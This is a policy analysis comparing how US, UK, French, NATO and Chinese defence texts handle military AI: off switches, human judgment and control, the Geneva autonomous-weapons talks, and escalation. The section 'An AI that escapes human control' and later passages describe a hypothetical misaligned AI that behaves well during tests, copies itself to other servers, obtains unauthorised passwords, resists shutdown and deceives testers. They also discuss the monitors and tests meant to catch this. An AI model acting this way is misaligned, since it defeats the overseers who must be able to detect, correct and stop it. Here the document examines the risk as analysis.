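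The UK Ministry of Defence orders staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Staff must also safely halt development or deployment when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or "catastrophic risks are present". A team may therefore have to stop before anything has gone wrong, even if its system is still in development. The wording comes almost verbatim from the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, published in January 2023. That framework is voluntary and recommends that work "should cease", which the British ministry changed to "must be halted".

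The weak point is how the ministry decides which projects need close attention. It rates each use of AI by residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. The rating determines who must approve the project, from a business unit up to ministers. A very dangerous system with a good off switch can therefore get a modest rating, and the people who approve it may never ask what happens if the switch fails. Teams must separately analyse how a system could fail, which should reveal the problem, but that analysis does not itself determine who approves the project.

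China's State Council Information Office writes that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". It does not specify whose actions, which could be those of a machine that fires without permission or of a soldier who uses the machine without orders. In the same white paper, it claims that China's safeguards prevent any "unauthorized or accidental launch" of nuclear missiles. The two words evidently mean different things there, and in the next sentence the office stresses that units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission. If "unauthorized" has the same meaning in the passage on AI, Beijing is worried about disobedience, by people or machines, at least as much as about malfunction.

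American officials judge a system's behaviour by what its designers and commanders intended. In the Chinese wording, the standard is what someone permitted. The two standards usually give the same result, but not always. If a battalion commander switches a drone to autonomous mode without permission and it destroys exactly the tank he wanted, the strike is unauthorized but not unintended. If headquarters approves an autonomous search of a valley and the drone destroys a tractor, the strike is unintended even though every step was approved. An off switch might prevent the second strike but not the first, because the commander himself controls the switch.

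American wording has since moved closer to China's concern. In June 2026 the White House ordered that the new version of Directive 3000.09 ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

In a 2021 opinion, France's Defence Ethics Committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it described as able to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and to act without any human command assessing the situation. The British defence ministry's description of autonomous systems, by contrast, accepts that they may use machine learning to change their own actions without human intervention. The ministry relies on procedures that keep checking whether the changed behaviour is still acceptable.

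### Commanders who cannot keep up

A headquarters can lose control of a battle even if every system follows its rules. Suppose planning software proposes 60 strikes an hour and an officer needs four minutes to check each one. The officer clears 15 an hour, so after two hours 90 proposals are waiting. The newest will wait six hours, and by then the target has probably driven away. Four officers could keep up if none of them took a break. The headquarters could avoid adding officers by cutting each check to one minute, but then the software would in effect be running the battle, even though the records would show that a person approved every strike.

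None of the American, British, NATO and Chinese texts discussed here describes this danger outright. They mostly present speed as an outside threat or as something to acquire. NATO warned in 2021 that AI would "escalate the speed of the threats we face". The foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 welcomes decision-support software because it can speed up operational planning. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy makes "speed wins" an expectation for all staff and aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

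Directive 3000.09 implicitly accepts that people can be too slow to choose targets. The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are time-critical or overwhelming in number. The exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not those that target people. Letting the machine choose targets makes sense for a ship with seconds to react, but the directive does not address the next step, in which both sides apply that reasoning to more and more of the battle.

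When officials do write that oversight must keep pace, they tend to mean with technical progress. The White House wants accountability to keep up with "the evolution of AI capabilities", and the British ministry wants risk management to keep up with how fast developers change their systems. Both concern change over months, rather than the minutes a commander has to assess 60 strikes that software has just proposed.

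Chinese military writers have a concept that fits the problem better, called war control. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, describes it as the effort of a country's leaders to limit a war's outbreak, development, scale, intensity and aftermath. Political leaders set the aims, and commanders keep the fighting within those aims by choosing what to attack, with which weapons, how far to go and when to stop. War control differs from restraint because a force can also gain control by seizing the initiative early and hitting hard, so that the enemy has to fight on the force's terms.

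War control requires leaders to learn what their forces are doing, compare it with the political aim, and send a new order if the two have drifted apart, and it requires units to obey in time. Each step takes time, and some involve a committee. If software shortens the cycle of finding and striking targets to a few minutes, units may go through dozens of cycles before a correction reaches them. Suppose leaders want to confine an operation to ships, but a targeting program set to protect the fleet adds the coastal radars that guide the enemy's missiles. Each strike would make sense as a way to protect the fleet, but by evening the country would be bombing the enemy's territory, which its leaders had meant to avoid.

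The concept comes from professional writing, and the Chinese government does not use it in the AI passage of its white paper. China's State Council Information Office does write of containing cyber crises and managing crises in space, so it had the vocabulary. The closest line on AI is that human beings "rather than weapons should be the decisive element" in a war's outcome. That echoes Mao Zedong, who wrote in 1938 that people, not things, are decisive, so it is poor evidence of any new worry about machine speed.

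### An AI that escapes human control

In this scenario, the AI works against the people trying to control it. Developers cannot fully write down what they want from an AI, so they train it on examples and rewards. It may learn to pursue something slightly different, a problem called misalignment. A weak system with the wrong goal is only a nuisance, but a very capable one might work out that it cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off. To avoid that, it could behave well during tests, copy its software to other computers or obtain passwords it was not meant to have. None of this requires hatred of humans or anything like consciousness. Researchers disagree about how likely it is and how soon it could happen.

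This danger is missing from Directive 3000.09, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, JSP 936, both public summaries of NATO's AI strategies and the AI passage in China's white paper. The January 2026 American strategy comes closest to mentioning it. In that strategy, Secretary Hegseth tells the Department of War to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI researcher would read this as a cabinet member acknowledging the risk of misalignment and accepting it.

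Hegseth may instead have used "alignment" to mean agreement among officials. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with one another, and officials often talk of seeking alignment when they want every office to consent before anyone acts. The sentence would then mean that the department should not wait for everybody to agree. Hegseth does not define the word. The technical reading seems somewhat more likely, because the sentence weighs one risk of fielding AI against another, but two words are too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

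His next orders matter more than the phrase. He lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to remove where they inhibit rapid fielding, and he wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. A tester who suspects that a model behaves differently when it detects a test would have less than a month to find out, then would have to start again with the next model.

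The White House memorandum requires steerable AI, which is the closest an American order comes to demanding alignment, and directs agencies to prioritise research on the subject. But its definition of incident response covers degraded performance and lost data, whether from malfunctions or attacks, so a model that competently pursues the wrong objective does not fit that definition well.

The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. In it, Biden told the government's AI Safety Institute to test leading models for, among other things, the ability to carry out malicious behaviour autonomously and to automate the development of other models that could do so. Those are two of the abilities an escaping AI would need. The public text of Trump's replacement contains no equivalent. Removing the subject is better evidence of a change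 in priorities than its absence from the directive, which has left it out since 2012. Trump also ordered a classified annex and new testing methods, and either could bring the subject back.

Congress also sets rules by statute, which the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. It also calls for a steering committee on the future of AI, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The committee provision is the closest thing to a legal duty to think about highly capable systems, but that planning need not cover the possibility that they escape human control.

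In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence takes its position on how to define AI from Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021, a civilian document. In that strategy the government also said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", but the ministry left this risk out. The British rule about "catastrophic risks" is broad enough to cover an AI that evades control, but it does not mention that possibility.

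In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO described frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and called safety concerns about emerging AI "significant, particularly for military use", but did not list those concerns. The statement appears under a heading about hostile interference and adversaries' use of AI, and the remedy that follows is to influence international norms. Norms might restrain a rival government, but they would do little about a model that an alliance could no longer control itself.

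The split between civilian and military documents is clearest in China. In September 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, issued in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. China's State Council Information Office published its white paper about ten weeks later. The paper's passage on military AI promises readiness for "worst-case scenarios" without describing any.

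China, the United States, Britain and France had already acknowledged the problem in November 2023, when they signed the Bletchley Declaration. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

| Issuer | Related wording in a defense or national security text | Civilian text that covers AI beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| China | "Worst-case scenarios", undefined | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025; Bletchley Declaration |
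| United States | "Imperfect alignment", undefined; a requirement for steerable AI | Bletchley Declaration |
| United Kingdom | "Catastrophic risks" as grounds for halting work | National AI Strategy, 2021; Bletchley Declaration |
| France | Weapons that change their own operating rules | Bletchley Declaration |
| NATO | "Significant" safety concerns, not listed | None; NATO is a military alliance |

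The gap may simply reflect a division of labour. Companies train the most capable models, civilian agencies study them, and defence ministries buy them. An arms control white paper is also an odd place to discuss a danger that doesn't come from another state. But a defence ministry gives AI agents access that few civilian users would, including to classified networks, targeting data and perhaps weapons. If misaligned systems are dangerous mainly because of what they can access, defence ministries need rules for them too.

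### What an off switch can do

An off switch works if someone notices the problem, can still reach the system, has time to act and is willing to act, and if the system then stays off. These conditions often hold when a system strays past its limits. For example, a patrol robot that wanders off its route is visible, it still responds to radio commands, and its operators can do without it for an afternoon. The main exceptions are jamming and very fast weapons, where built-in limits on how long and where a system can operate provide some protection.

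When a headquarters has fallen behind its own software, the staff can still switch it off, but nobody wants to. Doing so in mid-battle would leave them without their picture of the front while the enemy's software kept running, and their officers may never have planned a strike by hand. The software is also within its limits, so there is no unintended behaviour to detect, and the British order to withdraw a system behaving outside acceptable bounds does not apply. Useful measures have to come earlier. A commander could limit the software's proposals per hour to the number the staff can check, or schedule pauses in which people compare the fighting with its political aim.

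Almost every condition could fail with an AI that evades control. It may conceal the behaviour that would prompt someone to switch it off, and if it has copied itself to other servers, turning off the first achieves little. The self-defending systems that the UK Ministry of Defence suggests as protection against hackers could make matters worse. A system that resists interference must be able to tell an intruder from its owner, and a misaligned one would already have defences it could use against its owner. The precautions that might help come before deployment: tests designed to catch concealment, tight limits on which networks and passwords a system can use, and a separate monitor that the system cannot alter. Governability includes a duty to detect problems, which would matter most here, but neither the Pentagon nor NATO explains how to detect problems that a system conceals.

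Losing control can also mean that a supplier or an adversary is able to disable or change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Arms Control Today reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 concerned safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In June the White House ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change such a system, at least without the government's knowledge and approval. The case for the order is strong, because otherwise a supplier, or a hacker who broke into the supplier, could turn off an army's software in wartime. But the supplier usually understands the model better than its customer does. If a company learned after delivery that its model had been deceiving testers, it would have to persuade the government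 to shut the model down.

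## Human judgment and human control over the use of force

Governments have standards for who decides whether a machine may start and how much of each attack a person must decide. American officials write about human judgment, while Chinese, British and French officials write about human control. Judgment means weighing whether an attack is lawful and worth making, and control means power over what the weapon does. A person can have one without the other. A gunner who thinks hard before firing an unguided shell exercises judgment but has no control over the shell once it leaves the barrel. A drone pilot who flies into whatever a colleague points at has plenty of control but exercises very little judgment.

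### The American standard

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and the Pentagon kept it in the 2023 revision.

The human judgment requirement in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies to a weapon's design. A weapon complies if it allows people to exercise judgment when they use it. A separate provision requires those people to use it with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement. The judgment may come from a commander instead of an operator. If a commander sends a drone to find and attack trucks in a valley, the decision to send it may be the only human judgment in the attack.

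The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the American delegation said that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It also argued that more manual control does not always produce better attacks. For example, a missile that homes in on a tank may carry out the commander's intention better than a rocket that a frightened soldier aims by hand.

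The Congressional Research Service reads the Pentagon directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of the weapon itself. The Pentagon sets no minimum time for a decision, bans no category of weapon, and does not require a person to approve each attack. Its main safeguard is a review of autonomous weapons by senior officials, so in practice a few officials decide, usually in private, what counts as "appropriate."

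This flexibility is useful because a fixed rule that suited a drone over a city would not work for a ship under missile attack. But if the right level of judgment always depends on the circumstances, outsiders can rarely show that a weapon fell short of it.

### The British standard

In the cover note to its rulebook, JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on "meaningful human control (and therefore human responsibility and accountability)", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". In its 2022 policy paper, the ministry explained that involvement could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A person who sets the area, the hours and the type of target can therefore count as controlling an attack without seeing the target.

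Britain spreads human control over a system's whole life. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks describes human decisions from political direction and design through testing and mission planning to the assessment after an attack. This is realistic, since an engineer who decides what a recogniser classifies as a tank influences more strikes than any single operator. The danger is that each person will assume someone else has checked the target.

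The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that teams could make a given concept acceptable by following the rulebook. They may change the weapon or the wider "system of systems" around it. For example, a drone without a radio link might be acceptable because a crewed aircraft checks the area for civilians first. That may be good practice, but it makes it hard to prove that a concept is unacceptable, because a team can always point to control somewhere else in the system.

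### How Britain and NATO define autonomy

British ministers have often said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. What that promise covers depends on the definition of "autonomous". Under 2017 British doctrine, an autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent, perceive its surroundings and choose its own course of action from several alternatives. Systems that did not meet this standard were classed as "automated".

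NATO's agreed definition of autonomy has a much lower threshold than the British doctrine of 2017. A system is autonomous if it can function without outside intervention, within parameters set by its programming, in line with desired goals and based on acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of its situation. The system does not have to understand anyone's intent. A drone that searches a square of sea and attacks the warships it recognises is autonomous under NATO's definition but would probably have counted as automated under the British doctrine.

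A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British definition was out of step with those of most other governments. At the time, the promise ruled out almost nothing, because no machine understood a commander's intent in any useful sense. It would rule out more today, since AI agents can turn a general written instruction into a plan. The ministry has since moved towards looser descriptions of autonomy, and in 2024 the government told another Lords committee that it would not adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon.

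### France and NATO

Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said in 2019 that the country would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control. Two years later, the Defence Ethics Committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which can rewrite their own rules and act without a human command, but accepted "lethal weapon systems integrating autonomy" on conditions. These systems may identify, classify and even engage targets by themselves, but a commander must set their task and its limits, which the systems may not rewrite.

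The refusal therefore covers very few weapons. A drone that hunts for radars for six hours within a fixed area falls into the permitted category, because a commander chose the area and the drone cannot enlarge it. Nearly everything armies are known to be building would too.

In February 2025, around the time of the AI summit it hosted, France launched the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems. Its signatories affirm that responsibility can never pass to machines. They also promise not to let a weapon make life-and-death decisions while "operating completely outside human control" and a responsible chain of command. The word "completely" narrows this promise, because a weapon under very slight human control is not completely outside it. The declaration is a political commitment that no court could enforce.

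In NATO's 2021 principles, members undertake to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with clear human responsibility, but they do not promise human control. This principle, headed responsibility and accountability, is worded much like the Pentagon's of 2020. It is firmer about who answers for a decision than about how to make it, which is understandable for an alliance whose members have their own courts and rules of engagement. It covers every use of AI, including software that only advises.

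### China's two positions

China's State Council Information Office writes in its November 2025 white paper that people bear "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must remain under human control. The word "ultimate" leaves open when a person must exercise judgment, so a general who approved a campaign three weeks earlier could bear ultimate responsibility for a strike that no one considered on the day it happened.

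China's account of which weapons states should ban is much more precise. In April 2018, it submitted a position paper to the UN talks that gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic features:

- The weapon carries enough explosive, or another means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
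- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, so an off switch would be enough to exclude it, as would software that could tell a tank from a bus. A weapon with all five would already be illegal, since the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, and no military would want a weapon that might attack its own troops and that nobody could stop. China expressed support that month for a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them, and the ban would have placed almost no constraint on its armed forces.

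A Chinese working paper of July 2022 distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons, which closely resemble those in the 2018 paper, from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out a drone that finishes its mission after jamming has cut its radio link. The Pentagon could approve such a drone under its directive. China may not mean the requirement so literally, but if it does, its standard for acceptable weapons is stricter in this respect than the American one.

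### Eighty targets an hour

Suppose an officer in a command post receives targets from a decision-support system, each with an image, a location, a label and a confidence score. The officer approves 80 an hour and spends 45 seconds on each, which leaves no time for a break. If one in 20 approved targets is wrong, the officer authorises four wrong strikes an hour, or 32 in an eight-hour shift.

This arrangement complies with Directive 3000.09 because the officer selects every target and the directive does not cover the software that proposes them. The Pentagon's 2020 principles do cover the software and require judgment and care, but they don't specify whether 45 seconds is enough time to exercise them.

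NATO's principle gives the same result. It makes clear who is responsible but leaves open whether the officer took enough care. The arrangement is also compatible with the French refusal, since a person decides on every strike. The French task force of 2019 asked for "sufficient human control" but published no measure of it. The arrangement meets China's standard if the officer has authority to approve the strikes, because a person is then in control and bears responsibility.

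Only the British standard gives an assessor a clear reason to object. JSP 936 covers decision-support software, and the word "meaningful" describes the quality of control as well as its presence. An assessor could argue that an officer who has no time to consult a second source and never rejects a proposal is not exercising meaningful control. The project team could reasonably reply that 45 seconds might be enough for a final check if analysts had already spent two hours on each target, since the British approach also counts the analysts' work. The ministry gives no threshold that would settle the argument.

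A usable standard would need to measure the officer's attention. Supervisors could slip known mistakes into the queue of proposed targets, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many the officer catches. An officer who catches 19 out of 20 is exercising judgment even at this speed, unlike one who catches two. Neither NATO nor any of the four countries publishes such a test as part of its standard.

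### A gun that fires by itself

Suppose a ship carries a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles, roughly like the US Navy's Phalanx. When a sailor switches it to automatic, it tracks fast objects heading for the ship and fires at them without further human approval. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in about 67 seconds. If an officer needs 45 seconds to judge each target, the crew could judge one missile in that time but not two.

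Under the American directive, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own is an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from senior review as a missile defence if a sailor supervises it. The crew exercises judgment in deciding when to switch it on, for instance after checking that no airliners are nearby. A similar gun that guarded a fence and fired at people would need the review, although reviewers could still approve it.

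Britain can count both the preset limits and the sailor's supervision as human involvement. For France, the gun is a lethal weapon that integrates autonomy, because it cannot rewrite its own rules and a commander decides when to use it. For NATO, responsibility for the gun clearly lies with the captain. The off switch is enough to put the gun outside China's 2018 definition, and it also meets the 2022 Chinese paper's requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon.

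| Standard | Officer approving 80 targets an hour | Automatic gun on a ship |
|---|---|---|
| United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Passes the directive; no answer on pace | Passes, without senior review if a sailor supervises |
| United Kingdom: "meaningful human control" | Could fail; no threshold for "meaningful" | Passes through preset limits and supervision |
| France: no fully autonomous lethal weapons | Passes; no measure of "sufficient" control | Passes as a weapon that integrates autonomy |
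| NATO: responsibility and accountability | Responsibility is clear; no answer on care | Passes |
| China: human control and "ultimate responsibility" | Passes if the officer has authority | Passes, and falls outside the 2018 definition |

The gun passes all five standards although no person decides on any of its targets. That seems right, because few harmless things fly towards a warship at 300 metres per second, so most of the important judgment is made when someone decides to switch the gun on. The officer's targets are people, vehicles and buildings, which are much easier to mistake for something else. Yet four of the five standards provide no firm basis for objecting to the officer's pace, because they are better suited to establishing that a person took part than to measuring what that person contributed.

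The answer for the gun also depends on where the ship is, because switching it on near a busy airport could be reckless. The American and British standards allow for this with the words "appropriate" and "context-appropriate", but the crew would have to apply those words without further guidance.

### Joining the two words in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and kept revising a single draft, which delegates called the rolling text.

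The clause on the human role changed repeatedly. The July 2024 version called for "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", combining Britain's term, "involvement", with America's, "judgement". A November version changed this to "control and judgement", and the 2025 drafts reversed the order to "judgement and control".

The July 2024 draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024), a British group that campaigns on weapons law, welcomed this as a way to stop governments from exploiting loopholes. The wording could have covered the case of the officer with 80 targets an hour, if 45 seconds of attention per target counts as nominal input.

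By December 2025 that extension was gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system whose targets are each approved by an officer does not meet this definition, so the draft's advice on reducing automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, does not apply to it. The ship's gun is still covered, because a weapon can meet the definition even if its target parameters are set in advance.

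The December draft listed practical measures for keeping the weapons it defined under human judgment and control. It said that states should keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, and should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person, and that people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should be able to disable itself. These measures are more specific than most of the national standards, but the draft only recommended them.

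Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair also moved the clause from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part specifically about autonomous weapons. The move matters legally because a requirement for human control under existing law would bind every state today, while a new requirement would bind only the states that accept a future treaty.

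Campaigners objected to other changes. According to Article 36 (2025), the November 2024 draft contained both a duty to maintain human control and a ban on weapons without it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the December draft kept the duty but did not make clear that a lack of control warranted a ban. It also regretted that the chair had deleted a requirement that weapons be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for them. By July 2026 the chair had restored similar wording, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) welcomed.

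The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September, in den Bosch deleted a paragraph on manufacturing weapons that could not comply with the law. He explained, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" risked weakening duties states already had.

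On the last day he explained the revised definition, according to a United Nations transcript. It classifies a weapon by what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation of tanks, those tanks are a "specific group of targets". By contrast, a weapon that chooses its own targets from a category, such as all tanks in the area, counts as autonomous. The Pentagon's directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in nearly the same way.

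The group adopted its report by consensus, but accounts of the crucial phrase differ. Human Rights Watch gives it as "human control and judgment". The Turkish delegate, speaking shortly before the adoption, and the American delegate, speaking after it, both said "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. If their wording is exact, it helps a government that never accepted a duty of human control over each weapon. Italy's delegate said that people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting the following week. In 2025 the chair had asked delegations whether people could exercise control before a weapon selects its target, in a list of questions reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The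 Italian description seems to allow this, in which case switching on the ship's gun would be enough.

The compromise also removed some detail from the draft. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. France said the missing elements included limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters. The loss is awkward for France because its ethics committee wanted to renounce weapons that rewrite their own rules.

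### The Review Conference of November 2026

By early September, 76 states had told the group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its text. Automated Decision Research counted 70 of them as parties to the convention, about 55% of its members. Under the consensus rule, one objection can still block a decision.

The parties' seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Nearly 100 countries had called for negotiations on a binding ban, but the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate for one (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist reports that the parties instead asked the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this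 a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate calls for an instrument, while the earlier one called only for elements of one, but governments that do not want a treaty can still refuse one in 2028.

The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference. In September, however, its delegate had praised the agreed definition and the passages on control and judgment, and asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions and specialised subgroups. Washington thus wants detailed work on how existing law applies but opposes a commitment to turn that work into new law. Its own standard of "appropriate" judgment fits within a voluntary framework.

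In September, Britain spoke of finding a way forward that could "command broad support" but did not call for a treaty. This is consistent with JSP 936, in which the Ministry of Defence prefers process to lists of banned weapons.

France's delegate went further, saying that the new mandate could be for negotiating an instrument, but added that France would work towards whatever mandate everyone could accept. France also supports banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others, a two-part approach that matches the categories its ethics committee drew up in 2021.

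In its short September statement, China welcomed the report, supported continued development of rules within the convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not say whether it wanted the result to be binding. By joining the consensus, it accepted a definition far wider than its own of 2018, since the new one covers weapons that people can stop and weapons that distinguish between targets. This may be a real change of position. China may also have conceded little, because the group adopted the definition without prejudice to later understandings, and Beijing can return to its five features when the drafting starts.

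NATO is not a party to the convention and has no vote. Its members disagree about a binding agreement. Belgium was one of seven states that led the push for a binding protocol, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate one, and Turkey said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The alliance's principle of responsibility and accountability does not resolve this disagreement, because an ally can meet it with or without a treaty.

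## Escalation: speed, misreading and crises

A war can escalate even under a rule that keeps a person in charge of each weapon. Two commanders can both obey their own rules and still end up in a fight that neither government wanted, because each has to guess what the other is doing. Unintended escalation happens when a conflict grows wider or more violent than either side's leaders chose. It may start with an accident, such as a missile launched by mistake, or with a deliberate move that alarms the other side more than expected.

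### Five routes to a wider war

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with drones, automatic ship defences and targeting software. Neither government wants a war.

The most familiar worry is that AI could escalate a crisis faster than people can intervene. If each side's systems answer a hostile move within two minutes, and it takes 40 minutes to get two ministers and their interpreters on the telephone, the systems can trade 20 moves before anyone talks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) warns, without blaming any country, that AI could upset deterrence "by encouraging machine-speed escalation". It also lists machine-speed responses to threats among the benefits the ministry wants from AI, and describes a 2021 army trial in Estonia as an early step towards machine-speed command.

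The other governments mostly want more speed, as the United States does in its AI strategy of January 2026, or fear the enemy's speed, as NATO did in 2021. The French Navy's AI strategy, *Stratégie d’intelligence artificielle pour la guerre navale* (2025), aims to give units and headquarters more useful information so that they make better and timely decisions. China's white paper of November 2025 does not discuss decision speed in its passage on military AI. However, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a commentary on the white paper by Tianjiao Jiang, argues that AI shortens crises and overwhelms traditional defences. Jiang teaches at Fudan University and does not speak for the government.

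An accident can also look like an attack. If a drone in the strait mistakes a fishing boat for a warship and fires, the other navy can't tell from the shot that the drone malfunctioned. The British strategy covers this case in more detail than the Chinese or American texts do. The ministry expects AI-enabled forces to be hard to tell from conventional ones and to behave unexpectedly, whether by design, through cyberattack or because several systems interact badly. It also expects some to malfunction, especially if armed forces lower their safety standards in the rush to field them. That warning could apply to Britain too. The ministry adds that in a crisis it may be crucial to know whether a system used AI, and it wants to discuss codes of conduct with potential adversaries.

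Directive 3000.09 has rules to prevent unintended engagements, but they do not cover how a rival would interpret one. China's State Council Information Office uses the phrase "miscalculation and escalation" only about cyberspace, when objecting to the deployment of cyber forces in the Asia-Pacific.

Leaders may also trust a false assessment. The navy's software might combine radio traffic, ship movements and satellite images and report that the rival is about to attack, when the rival is only holding an exercise. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that specialists brought together by the research institute RAND feared commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists a similar worry about planners who rely on brittle recommendations they cannot inspect. The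 British strategy deals with deception from outside, saying that in extreme circumstances deepfakes and automated disinformation could paralyse national decision-making. It is much less direct about whether a government's own software could mislead its leaders into war without any interference.

A government may also risk machines where it would not risk crews. A navy that would keep a frigate out of disputed water might send an uncrewed boat, and a rival that would never have fired on the frigate might sink the boat. Incidents would then become more frequent, though each might matter less. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The British ministry is more pessimistic, saying that more autonomous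 platforms and less human involvement "could alter conflict thresholds and create spirals of violence". Neither the Chinese white paper nor the American AI strategy makes this point.

The last route to escalation involves nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power feels safe if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, and mobile launchers and submarines survive because they are hard to find. Software that searches satellite images or sonar recordings might find them. Even if it can't, a government that believes its missiles have become vulnerable may build more of them, put them on higher alert or plan to use them earlier. The specialists in Defense One's report also raised this danger. France has an obvious stake in it, since the invisibility of French submarines secures the country's ability to strike back, according to the defence ministry's magazine, Esprit défense (2026).

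This is the route the Chinese white paper comes closest to naming. China's State Council Information Office writes that missile defence and the military use of space, cyberspace and AI are changing the balance between attack and defence. It says this challenges strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for an advantage. The office blames "a certain country" that seeks absolute superiority, keeps adjusting its nuclear policies and has stationed intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. The description fits the United States, which the office names when it compares defence budgets. The complaint covers American policy as a whole, and AI is one of several items in it.

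The office writes that military AI should help maintain strategic stability and that China will not join an AI arms race. It also writes that China is modernising its forces in line with global military trends, so its promise depends heavily on what counts as an arms race. The British ministry considers the use of AI within strategic systems a risk to strategic stability but does not blame anyone for it.

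France's main strategy document, the *Revue nationale stratégique 2025* (SGDSN, 2025), focuses on Russia, which its English version mentions 50 times by the count of IRIS (2025), a Paris think tank. In its account of the Russian threat, the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, describes escalation as deliberate. It notes that Moscow fired a nuclear-capable ballistic missile at Ukraine, revised its nuclear doctrine and threatened Europe. President Macron's foreword lists AI separately from the Russian threat, as part of a technological revolution. This approach is reasonable for a country that expects a deliberate attack, but in a crisis that starts with a software fault there is no aggressor to deter.

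| Issuer | Text | What it names | Whom it blames |
|---|---|---|---|
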